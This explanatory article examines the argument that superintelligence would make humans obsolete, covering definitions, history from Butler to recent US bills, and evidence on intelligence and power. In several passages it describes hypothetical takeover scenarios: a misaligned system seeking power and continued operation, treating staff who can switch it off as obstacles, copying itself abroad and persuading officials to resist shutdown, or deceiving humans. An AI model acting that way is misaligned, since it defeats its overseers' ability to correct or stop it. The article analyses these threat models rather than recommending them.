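# Superintelligence and human obsolescence: what the term means, why superior intelligence is expected to bring dominance, and the case against

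## The claim that superintelligence would make humans obsolete

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an artificial intelligence (AI) system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, though other writers use a higher or lower threshold. Such a system remains hypothetical, but many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building one in the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), an appeal from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology.

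Many warnings about AI rest on the claim that a superintelligence would make humans obsolete. On this view, people could not compete with it, earn a living alongside it or make the decisions that shape their lives. A tool becomes obsolete when it still works but nobody has a reason to use it. Applied to people, the word describes a world that can run without human work, judgement or consent.

### The argument, premise by premise

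Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI system surpasses humans across a broad range of abilities.
2. Ability of this kind brings power.
3. Either people cannot contest the resulting lead, or human contributions stop being worth what they cost.
4. Humans therefore lose control of their future.

Premise 1 is a forecast of something well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that performs about as well as humans on most or all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would far outperform people. Its superiority must also be broad, because chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without gaining power over anyone.

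Premise 2 is a causal claim that does not follow from premise 1. Universities employ many brilliant people who have little power over others. Anyone who asserts premise 2 has to explain how ability turns into money, weapons, followers or legal authority, and how quickly.

Premise 3 covers two different scenarios. In the first, the system (or whoever commands it) competes for power and gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. In the second, companies, governments and individuals replace people with cheaper and better machines through a series of sensible decisions, without any fight. Researchers call this process gradual disempowerment. Either scenario is enough to reach the conclusion, so a critic who shows that no AI could win a war against humanity has answered only the first.

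The conclusion is about control rather than welfare. People who had lost control of their future might still live comfortably, for as long as whatever held control provided for them.

Some evidence suggests that opponents of the claim mostly doubt that events would unfold as described, and that few of them think losing control would be fine. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk into conclusions and supporting premises. It then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and found that 7,526 of 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. In an average pair, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 25.7% were about forecasts and only 11.1% were about values. For arguments about jobs, forecasts alone accounted for 47.8%. The sample is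 a single podcast and language models did the sorting, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked.

Two of the guests illustrate the point. The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that breakthroughs spread through the industry too fast for any one actor to keep a decisive lead, and that personal AI assistants would shield people from manipulation by hostile systems. Both are attacks on premise 3. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who regards the control of superintelligence as effectively impossible, replies in substance that countermeasures work only where people can recover from a failure, and that an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. (The two men never debated; Koçak and colleagues compared their separate interviews.)

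### The system's motives are a separate premise

The four steps describe only what a superintelligence could do and what would happen to the value of human effort once it existed. The conclusion that it would seize power or hurt people requires a further premise about its motives.

Two concepts, misalignment and instrumental goals, usually fill that gap. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. This requires no malice. A system whose only task is to raise a factory's output might treat the staff who can switch it off as an obstacle. Instrumental goals are goals that a system pursues because they help it reach others. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any purpose, so systems with very different final goals might all seek them. *Quotes*, a page from the campaign group PauseAI, credits the AI researcher Geoffrey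 Hinton with saying that gaining more control is a subgoal that helps with almost every goal.

Sceptics answer that engineers design AI systems, whereas evolution shaped animals, and that a designed system need not have a drive to dominate. Koçak and colleagues found this reply in six of the optimistic arguments. Fourteen pessimistic arguments relied on a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans. A person could accept premises 1 to 3 and still take either side of this dispute.

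How much the system's motives matter depends on which version of premise 3 is used. To take over, the system would have to want power, or something that power would help it get. It could replace human workers without any such motive. A perfectly obedient machine can put a translator out of business if customers prefer to use it.

### Three kinds of obsolescence

Warnings about superintelligence often run together three conditions that can arise separately.

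Economic obsolescence means that human work is no longer worth paying for. Suppose an AI system translates contracts better than any human translator and costs a few pence per document. A human translator is as skilled as before, but she can no longer earn enough from translating to cover her rent. The full claim requires the same to happen in nearly every occupation at once, so that she has no other work to move to.

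Strategic obsolescence means that people cannot win a conflict against the system or those who control it. For example, a government might order the shutdown of a system that had predicted the order, copied itself to other countries and persuaded several ministers to resist. The government would lose even though its officials still had jobs and salaries.

People become obsolete in decision-making when they must rely on advice they cannot check. For example, a health ministry might adopt an AI system's plan for an epidemic because the system's earlier plans saved lives, even though nobody at the ministry understands its reasoning. The minister still signs the order, but her signature is a formality, because she could refuse only by choosing a plan she has good reason to think is worse.

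These conditions can reinforce one another. For instance, a population whose labour nobody needs has less bargaining power. But a person without paid work may still vote, own shares and understand what the government is doing, so evidence for one kind of obsolescence is not automatically evidence for the others.

All three differ from extinction. Horses lost most of their economic role in the twentieth century but did not die out. Conversely, an engineered virus could kill everyone while every human skill was still in demand. An existential risk is a risk of either human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future, which people could survive. On that definition, an irreversible loss of control would normally count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. The 2025 statement lists economic obsolescence, disempowerment and extinction as distinct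 concerns. A commentary supporting it, *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, also distinguishes the risk that everyone dies from the risk of losing control over the future, and argues that both should be very low before anyone proceeds.

### The history of the idea

The worry that machines will make humans obsolete is older than the computer. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* by the future novelist Samuel Butler, who signed it "Cellarius". Butler argued that machines had improved far faster than animals or plants, and that people were giving them a self-regulating power that would do for them what intellect had done for humans. He concluded that humans were building their own successors and would become "the inferior race", standing in relation to machines as horses and dogs now stand to humans.

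Butler expected the machines to keep humans and treat them kindly, because they would need humans to feed them, mend them and build the next generation. He knew this was a weak guarantee, since it would lapse if machines ever developed the means to reproduce on their own. Much of the letter is a joke (he looks forward to a fertile union between two steam engines), and it closes by demanding the destruction of every machine. But it raises a question that anyone making the argument seriously still has to answer, which is how long the machines would go on needing us. Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* records that Butler later worked the letter into his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

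In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk written for a BBC radio programme, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) asked his audience to assume that thinking machines were possible. He reasoned that they would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing moves from the machines' greater ability to their taking control within a few sentences, leaving premises 2 and 3 for others to supply.

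The statistician Irving John Good supplied a mechanism for premise 1. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a short and cheerful essay, Good (1962) proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. Science would advance explosively, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Good also expected efficient robots to cause unemployment, and said the machines would need to offer political and economic advice to make up for the problems they had caused. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978, but admitted he might be wrong.

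Three years later, Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid growth in AI ability that occurs because AI systems do the work of improving AI. Whether this growth speeds up or peters out depends on how much harder each further improvement becomes. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Whether that condition holds depends on the machine's motives. Good opened the paper by stating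 that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he did not mean it as a warning.

By 1964, fears about work had reached the business press. In the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man*, Burck (1964) named intolerable unemployment as one of three major fears about the computer, and had little patience with people who held that fear.

Joy (2000), *Why the future doesn't need us*, brought several arguments together for a wide readership. Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and his essay in Wired quotes two authors at length. One is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that robotic industries in a free market would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. In his account, economic obsolescence would lead to extinction unless governments intervened. He allowed that they might tax those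 industries and support people in style, perhaps for a long while.

The other is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy thought him criminally insane but found merit in one passage of his writing. In it, Kaczynski supposes that machines come to do everything better than people, and argues that people could lose power without surrendering it or having machines seize it. They would let machines make more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions became too complex for humans to make. Switching the machines off would then amount to suicide. Kaczynski also considered the case in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and everyone else is superfluous. The word "humans" in step 4 is therefore ambiguous, since most people could lose control of their future to machines that obey a few.

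Joy put these passages to his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, who answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about how people would feel and leaves open whether they would still be in charge.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked whether humanity should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and asked separately about automating all jobs and losing control of civilisation. Outsmarting people is premise 1, making them obsolete is premise 3, and replacing them could mean Butler's comfortable subordination or the end of the species. The letter does not argue for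 a particular answer and leaves the case to works cited in its notes. Its page shows 31,810 signatures.

The Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, and its newsletter reported almost 65,000 signatures that month. The statement lists "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" first among its concerns, ahead of lost freedoms, national security risks and possible extinction. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, described this as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.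 Even an entirely safe and controllable system could leave most people without paid work, so the requirement for public support is the statement's main safeguard against economic obsolescence.

The statement's own site showed 71,390 signatures, while the Future of Life Institute gave 134,015 on its list of open letters. These figures measure how many people are concerned and have no bearing on whether the premises are true.

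The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on product safety, job displacement and the sharing of economic gains. Its findings quote both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, alongside predictions from industry. Elon Musk expects AI and robots to replace all jobs, and Bill Gates expects that humans "won't be needed for most things". The findings also include Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes humanity out. The bill presents these as warnings of one kind, although they are forecasts of different outcomes and several come from people with a commercial interest in how capable the public believes AI to be.

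## How superintelligence is defined

Any definition of superintelligence has to settle which humans the system must beat, by how much, at which tasks, and at what cost. These humans (the comparison class) could be average people, the best individual, the best organisation or humanity as a whole, with or without AI tools. Small changes to these criteria can change whether a system counts as superhuman. CheXNet, a 2017 model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, outperformed three of the four radiologists in its study, so it is superhuman compared with an ordinary radiologist but not with the best one.

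Good required an ultraintelligent machine to far surpass any individual, whereas Bostrom's definition refers only to "human" performance and does not specify which humans the system is compared with. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement concerns AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" might mean each person individually or everyone working together, and a system could meet the first standard long before the second.

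Words like "far" and "significantly" don't specify a measurable margin. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, compares a system's lead over the best humans with the gap between the best humans and ordinary professionals. Chess ratings show how this works. The best human player is rated about 2,840 and the best programs about 3,700, a lead of 860 points. If the ordinary player is a serious amateur rated 1,500, that lead is about two-thirds of the human gap. If the ordinary player is a grandmaster rated 2,500, it is two and a half times the gap. The result depends heavily on who counts as ordinary, and most fields have no rating scale.

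The strictest usage requires a system to be better than all humans by a significant margin in every cognitive domain, or to perform perfectly where improvement is impossible, as in noughts and crosses, where nobody can beat a competent opponent. Such a system could still make mistakes. For example, it could not state the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. But no person or group could predict that its estimate would be 10% too low, because it would already have taken their reasons into account. Nor could a person reliably find a plan that served the system's goals better than its own plan.

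None of these definitions includes cost, so a system would qualify however much it cost to run. By contrast, a 2022 survey asked AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without specifying how much better.

The newest definition comes from a bill that Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced on 3 September 2026. Under their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an AI system counts as superintelligence if it meets either of two tests. It meets the first if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It meets the second if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

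| Definition | Which humans | By how much | At which tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Any individual, however clever | Far | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom (2014) | Unspecified | Far | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Strictest usage | Every human and, for predictions, every human group | A significant margin, or perfect performance | Every cognitive domain |
| 2025 statement | All humans | Significantly | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
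| AI Futures Project | The best humans | A lead measured against the gap between the best humans and ordinary professionals | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Performance test (Sanders and Casar) | Unspecified | No margin: matching is enough | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| Power test (Sanders and Casar) | Humanity as a whole | Enough to disempower it | Whatever that requires |

### The definition in the proposed US ban

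The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September 2026 and released its full text. It did not yet have a number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The definition had changed since the announcement. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The power test now also covers a system able to destroy humanity. The Associated Press, which received the bill before publication, paraphrased the performance test as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, without mentioning a range of tasks. Its report appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

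Dropping the word "match" makes a large difference because a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks is an AGI on the usual definition. The September 3 wording would therefore have permanently banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. This already mattered in practice. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the model could qualify as AGI.

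The revised wording still does not specify how far a system must exceed humans, or make clear which humans it is compared with. Existing language models translate, summarise and write code better than the average adult. Someone would have to list the domains and decide how many make up "most". These gaps matter more in a criminal statute than in a philosophy book, because the bill provides for up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty".

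An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, defines an "advanced" AI system as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to legislation. A developer can calculate that figure before training starts, although it measures the computation used in training rather than the system's ability. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance. None of the definitions in the table mentions autonomy, so a system that only answered questions, but answered them all brilliantly, could satisfy most of them.

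The Sanders and Casar bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reported that these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Three weeks earlier, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, had listed similar abilities alongside superintelligence itself, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

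Testing a machine for particular abilities is more workable than comparing it with "human cognitive performance" in general. A regulator can check, for example, whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent. But some of the precursors need tighter wording. Read literally, the capacity to deceive humans would cover a program that bluffs at poker.

Lawmakers elsewhere will face the same problem. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a British bill against "artificial superintelligence systems", drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It is a private members' bill, and these very rarely become law.

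President Donald Trump has used the word to mean AI in general, which includes software as simple as a spam filter. In September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Common Dreams quotes him promising to encourage superintelligence rather than rein it in. A listener with Bostrom's definition in mind would take this as a far more radical policy than a promise to support the AI industry.

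### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which correspond to different ways of beating people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A lawyer whose mind ran a thousand times faster than normal could fit about four years of office work into one eight-hour day. An hour's wait for a courier would feel to her like six weeks, so anything that depended on the physical world would hold her back. Bostrom suggests that a fast mind might partly avoid this by being very small or by living in a virtual environment. He expects digital minds to have a large advantage in speed, since their components could run ten million times faster than neurons. But a mind made of faster parts would not necessarily think faster by the same factor.

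A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. For example, a hundred thousand copies of a competent programmer could each search a different part of an operating system for security flaws. This works because the job is easy to split up. Finding a single fact on the internet is harder to split. In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed could find the fact in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching at once would be only slightly faster than one. The guide's author suspects that collective intelligence is a way of becoming faster or better, and may not be a separate kind of superiority.

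It is also unclear how much a collective gains from growing. A reader commenting on the guide said that, by his own counts, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Such counts cannot show which explanation is right, but either would limit what a developer gains from running more copies of a system.

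A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that no number of humans could do in practice, just as no number of chimpanzees could draft a commercial lease. A machine with a comparable advantage over people might grasp the chemistry of a whole cell at once and see why a drug fails as easily as a person recognises a face. This form of superintelligence is the hardest to measure, because nobody can say what would count as thinking twice as well.

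Bostrom argues that the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each handles well, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. A fast mind, for example, could spend what felt like centuries designing a better one. This works only if the starting mind is good enough for extra time to help. Chimpanzees with a thousand years to think would presumably still not design a human. People already design AI systems, so a human-level mind may well be good enough, but this is an assumption.

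### Four hard cases

A chess engine outplays every human by an enormous margin and costs almost nothing to run. It fails only on range, but that disqualifies it under every definition in the table except, conceivably, the power test, which does not mention range. A system that could only design pathogens would be just as narrow, yet it might pass the power test if it could also get the pathogens made and released.

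A large company is superhuman in some respects without being a superintelligence. No individual could design an airliner, organise its production and sell it in fifty countries, so an aircraft manufacturer outperforms every person at many tasks. But it does badly at work that can't be divided, such as writing a poem, which it can do only about as well as its best poet. It is also slow. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a shop employee can confront a thief at once, while any thinking about theft at the company level happened months or years earlier. And because a company consists of people, its success does not make human work unnecessary.

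An AI system that could beat every individual at every cognitive task, but could not outperform a large organisation, would meet Good's definition. It could make workers such as translators and lawyers obsolete, because they compete for jobs mostly as individuals. But it would have no clear advantage over governments and armies, which fight as organisations and would have AI tools of their own. This limit may not last, because an owner who could afford a hundred thousand copies of the system would have a large organisation too, provided the copies could coordinate.

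The last case is a system that beats experts but costs a thousand times as much. If a human translator charges £200 for a contract and the machine costs £200,000, the translator keeps her client. But a drug company might pay a thousand times a chemist's fee for a molecule that no chemist could find, and a government at war might pay far more for a plan. High costs therefore protect ordinary workers much better than they protect anyone's strategic position. These costs may also fall. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model spent about $3,000 a puzzle to outscore the average person on visual puzzles that people could solve for about $5 each, and later models have done better for less than a dollar each.

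The right comparison depends on the claim. A claim about jobs requires comparing the system with workers, taking their wages into account, while a claim about world domination requires comparing it with the strongest coalition of people and machines that could oppose it. Evidence that a system beats individual experts supports the claim about jobs if the system is also cheap, but it is much weaker evidence for the claim about domination.

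### The equivocation objection

Equivocation is using a word in one sense in one premise and in a different sense in another. This is easy to do with "intelligence", which can mean either skill at achieving goals or performance on cognitive tasks.

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter use the first sense. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition and rejects it. If those environments include markets, parliaments and battlefields, a system that far exceeds humans in this sense will get its way there almost by definition, so premise 2, that ability brings power, is close to a tautology. Premise 1 then becomes the harder one to defend, because it requires showing that a machine with this kind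 of ability is possible.

In the second sense, a system is intelligent if it does well at tasks such as proving theorems, diagnosing illness and writing software. Examiners can test this, so premise 1 is easier to support, but premise 2 becomes an open empirical question. It is a mistake to establish premise 1 with test results and then switch to the goal-achieving sense for premise 2. The bill's power test avoids this mistake by making power part of the definition, but such a definition cannot be evidence that intelligent machines become powerful.

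One detailed criticism accuses Bostrom's book of equivocation. It reconstructs his main argument in seven premises, the first four of which predict a catastrophe:

1. People are likely to develop superintelligence within decades or centuries.
2. A superintelligent agent would then probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. That agent would probably capture most of the resources in the reachable universe.
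4. It would probably use them in ways that conflict with human values.

The remaining three use this prediction to argue that work on AI safety is valuable. The prediction depends on a takeover and on the system's motives, but the argument for human obsolescence doesn't require either.

According to the criticism, Bostrom needs three different meanings of "intelligence" to make the prediction plausible. Sometimes the word covers the full range of human cognitive tasks. Elsewhere it means a single quantity, like IQ, that can rise or fall. In his discussion of goals, it refers to skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end.

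Rapid self-improvement is easiest to imagine if intelligence is a single quantity, because a system with more of it could be better at producing still more. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to acquire six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic production. A system that had mastered every human cognitive task would readily have all six, but one that was only good at planning might lack several. An absurd goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips, seems most believable in a pure planner, because a mind that had mastered all human thought, including moral reflection, might reconsider it. The critic concludes that no single meaning of "intelligence" makes all of these outcomes likely.

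Bostrom's defenders reply that self-improvement does not require intelligence to be a single quantity, because a system could improve several abilities at once, and a few underlying factors might account for progress in many fields. The critic responds that human abilities and the history of AI both suggest many specialised skills, and that Bostrom has to give evidence for common factors rather than say they might exist. Large language models now provide some of that evidence, since similar training methods have produced systems that can translate, write code and prove theorems, though not equally well. Defenders also observe that people with a deep knowledge of literature and moral philosophy have sometimes wanted terrible things. This shows that wide understanding does not guarantee good goals, but a human fanatic is still very different from a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

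The objection weakens the case for Bostrom's confidence more than the structure of his argument, which anyone can repair by using one definition throughout. The natural choice is performance across virtually all cognitive domains. Planning, persuasion and hacking are cognitive tasks, so the system would have those abilities by definition. The argument would still need a separate forecast of how fast the system reached that level and a separate premise about its goals. A gap between ability and power would also remain, because a brilliant general cannot win battles without an army. Some writers narrow this gap by discussing strategically superhuman agents, defined by the abilities most relevant to conflict.

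### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, think the field has chosen the wrong target. Their criticism is mainly of AGI, but it also applies to superintelligence, because most definitions of superintelligence also use human abilities as the reference point. They argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. People call themselves general because they can do, or learn to do, what humans do, which is circular.

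The paper's main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. He is good at chess only by human standards, and humans as a species are bad at it. Evolution equipped people to survive in the physical world, which is why walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard. For computers, the reverse is true, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox. According to the paper, we do not notice the limits of our abilities because we cannot see our own blind spots.

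The paper then argues that a useful definition of AGI must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and rejects the leading definitions on those grounds. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Goldfeder and colleagues call this inconsistent because it claims generality but covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones such as locomotion. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which the paper says nobody could assess because the list of tasks to test would keep growing.

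Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they define as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also fill gaps in what humans can do. They emphasize learning rather than what a system can do from the start, and propose measuring how quickly it acquires new skills.

Hassabis and Musk have replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the human brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and say it would be irrelevant even if true, because real people have limited time, memory and attention, and under those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

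Both sides can be right, since Hassabis and Musk describe an idealised brain and the paper describes actual ones. The dispute also matters less for human obsolescence than it first appears, because a machine that displaces people has to beat them at the things they do but need not solve every computable problem. If humans can do only a small part of what is possible, the machine has fewer abilities to surpass.

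The paper's case for specialisation is more relevant. It cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning algorithm works best on every possible problem, and argues that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating them. The theorem counts against a machine that excels at everything, but it does not rule out one that beats humans at every human task, since those tasks are a small and related subset of all possible problems. But if specialists do usually win, superhuman ability might be spread across many separate systems, none of which could plan a takeover alone. That would weaken the argument from decisive strategic advantage. It would leave the economic argument mostly intact, because a specialised program could put a translator out of work just as a general one could.

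Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is a demanding standard. A system that met it would satisfy much of premise 1, since it could learn to beat people at everything important. Like the definitions it is meant to replace, however, it does not specify who decides what is important, and the list of important tasks will grow just as the list of economically valuable ones does. Measuring the speed of learning does not avoid this problem, because an evaluator still has to choose which skills the system should learn.

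## Whether greater intelligence brings power: the evidence from animals and people

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the evidence for premise 2, that ability brings power, has to come from animals and people. The best-known argument starts from the fact that humans dominate much stronger animals. In the preface to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attributes this to a modest advantage in general intelligence, which led to language, technology and complex societies. The survival of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, and human survival might likewise come to depend on machines if they became much more intelligent than people. Russell named this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019).

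The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls his version the "second species" argument. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he says people control the world because intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. He expects AI systems to become better than people at those tasks. If obeying people were not one of the systems' goals, humans might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

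The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this the most succinct argument for AI risk, but he also calls it "very far from airtight". The analogy supports premise 2 only if intelligence is the reason humans dominate other apes, the difference between machines and people resembles the difference between people and apes, and people are roughly as helpless as gorillas were.

The last condition is the easiest to challenge. Gorillas did not design humans, test them before release or decide where they could live. Campanella (2024), who also warns of humanity being demoted to the status of gorillas, argues that the future of AI is in human hands because human ingenuity produced it. Carlsmith's version of the analogy, "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans," counters this argument, because making something does not guarantee control over it. Making it does give the makers opportunities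 that gorillas never had, but the analogy doesn't show whether they would use them well.

### Culture as the rival explanation

Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people lived in small bands and posed little threat to gorillas. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If greater intelligence did bring humans dominance, it did so only after a very long time.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues instead in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success to culture, meaning the skills, tools and rules that people copy from one another and improve over generations. No individual could invent more than a tiny part of it. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but did not prepare it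 the way the Yandruwandha did to make it safe. Both men died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had ordinary human brains but lacked the local knowledge they needed to survive.

*Limits to Learning*, a forum post about AGI, describes cultural evolution as ordinary learning with copying added, which lets a person's discoveries outlive them. The process was slow enough for human genes to adapt to it, and people became physically weaker, for example, as tools reduced their need for strength.

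Intelligence and culture are not fully separate explanations. *The evolution of animal 'cultures' and social intelligence* (2007) finds support among great apes for the claims that animals need to be clever to sustain a culture and that culture makes them clever. A small initial advantage in learning from others could therefore have grown into an enormous one. Bostrom would then be right about how human dominance started, and Henrich about why it became so great.

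### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the two explanations against each other. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children too young for school should beat apes by a similar margin at every kind of task. If humans are specialised for culture, they should be far ahead only at social tasks, such as learning from others.

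The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant worked alone with a human experimenter on 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. In one physical task, the participant had to track a hidden reward as it changed places. In one social task, the experimenter showed how to solve a simple but not obvious problem, and the participant then had to solve it.

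| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

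The children and chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks, while the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. (Participants could get some tasks right by guessing, so only the comparisons between species mean much.) On individual physical tasks, chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to reach a reward (74% to 23%), and children were better at using a noise to work out where a reward was hidden (85% to 61%).

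Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the results support the cultural explanation and give no support to the idea that humans differ only in general intelligence. But they acknowledge that the distinctive human skill might be understanding hidden causes of all kinds, including the thoughts behind other people's behaviour, because children did better at the causal tasks that did not involve handling a tool. That would be a much more general ability than a talent for culture.

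The social result also depends heavily on the social learning measure, which consisted of only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still substantial. Age is a bigger problem for the physical result. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers, and human brains mature slowly. Human adults are better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, but a test of toddlers cannot show whether this advantage comes from schooling and culture or from later brain growth.

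Later research raises a doubt about the tests. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys' results were largely comparable with those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar finding for ravens. Brain size may matter less than people assume, or the tasks may be too easy or too few to reveal differences in general intelligence. If the tasks are the problem, the tie between children and chimpanzees is weak evidence that the two don't differ in general intelligence. The gap in social skills is harder to dismiss, since the tests did detect it.

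### What each explanation predicts for AI systems

If general intelligence explains human dominance, a single machine with a large enough lead in intelligence might gain power largely by itself. It could work out what it needed to know, much as Bostrom supposes cleverer brains produced language and technology. The important thing to measure would then be the capability of the best system.

If the cultural explanation is right, a brilliant but isolated machine would achieve little. Herrmann and colleagues similarly claim that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills. On this view, power would come from a large population of AI systems that passed on their discoveries. Judging the danger would therefore require knowing how many systems were running and how well they shared what they learned.

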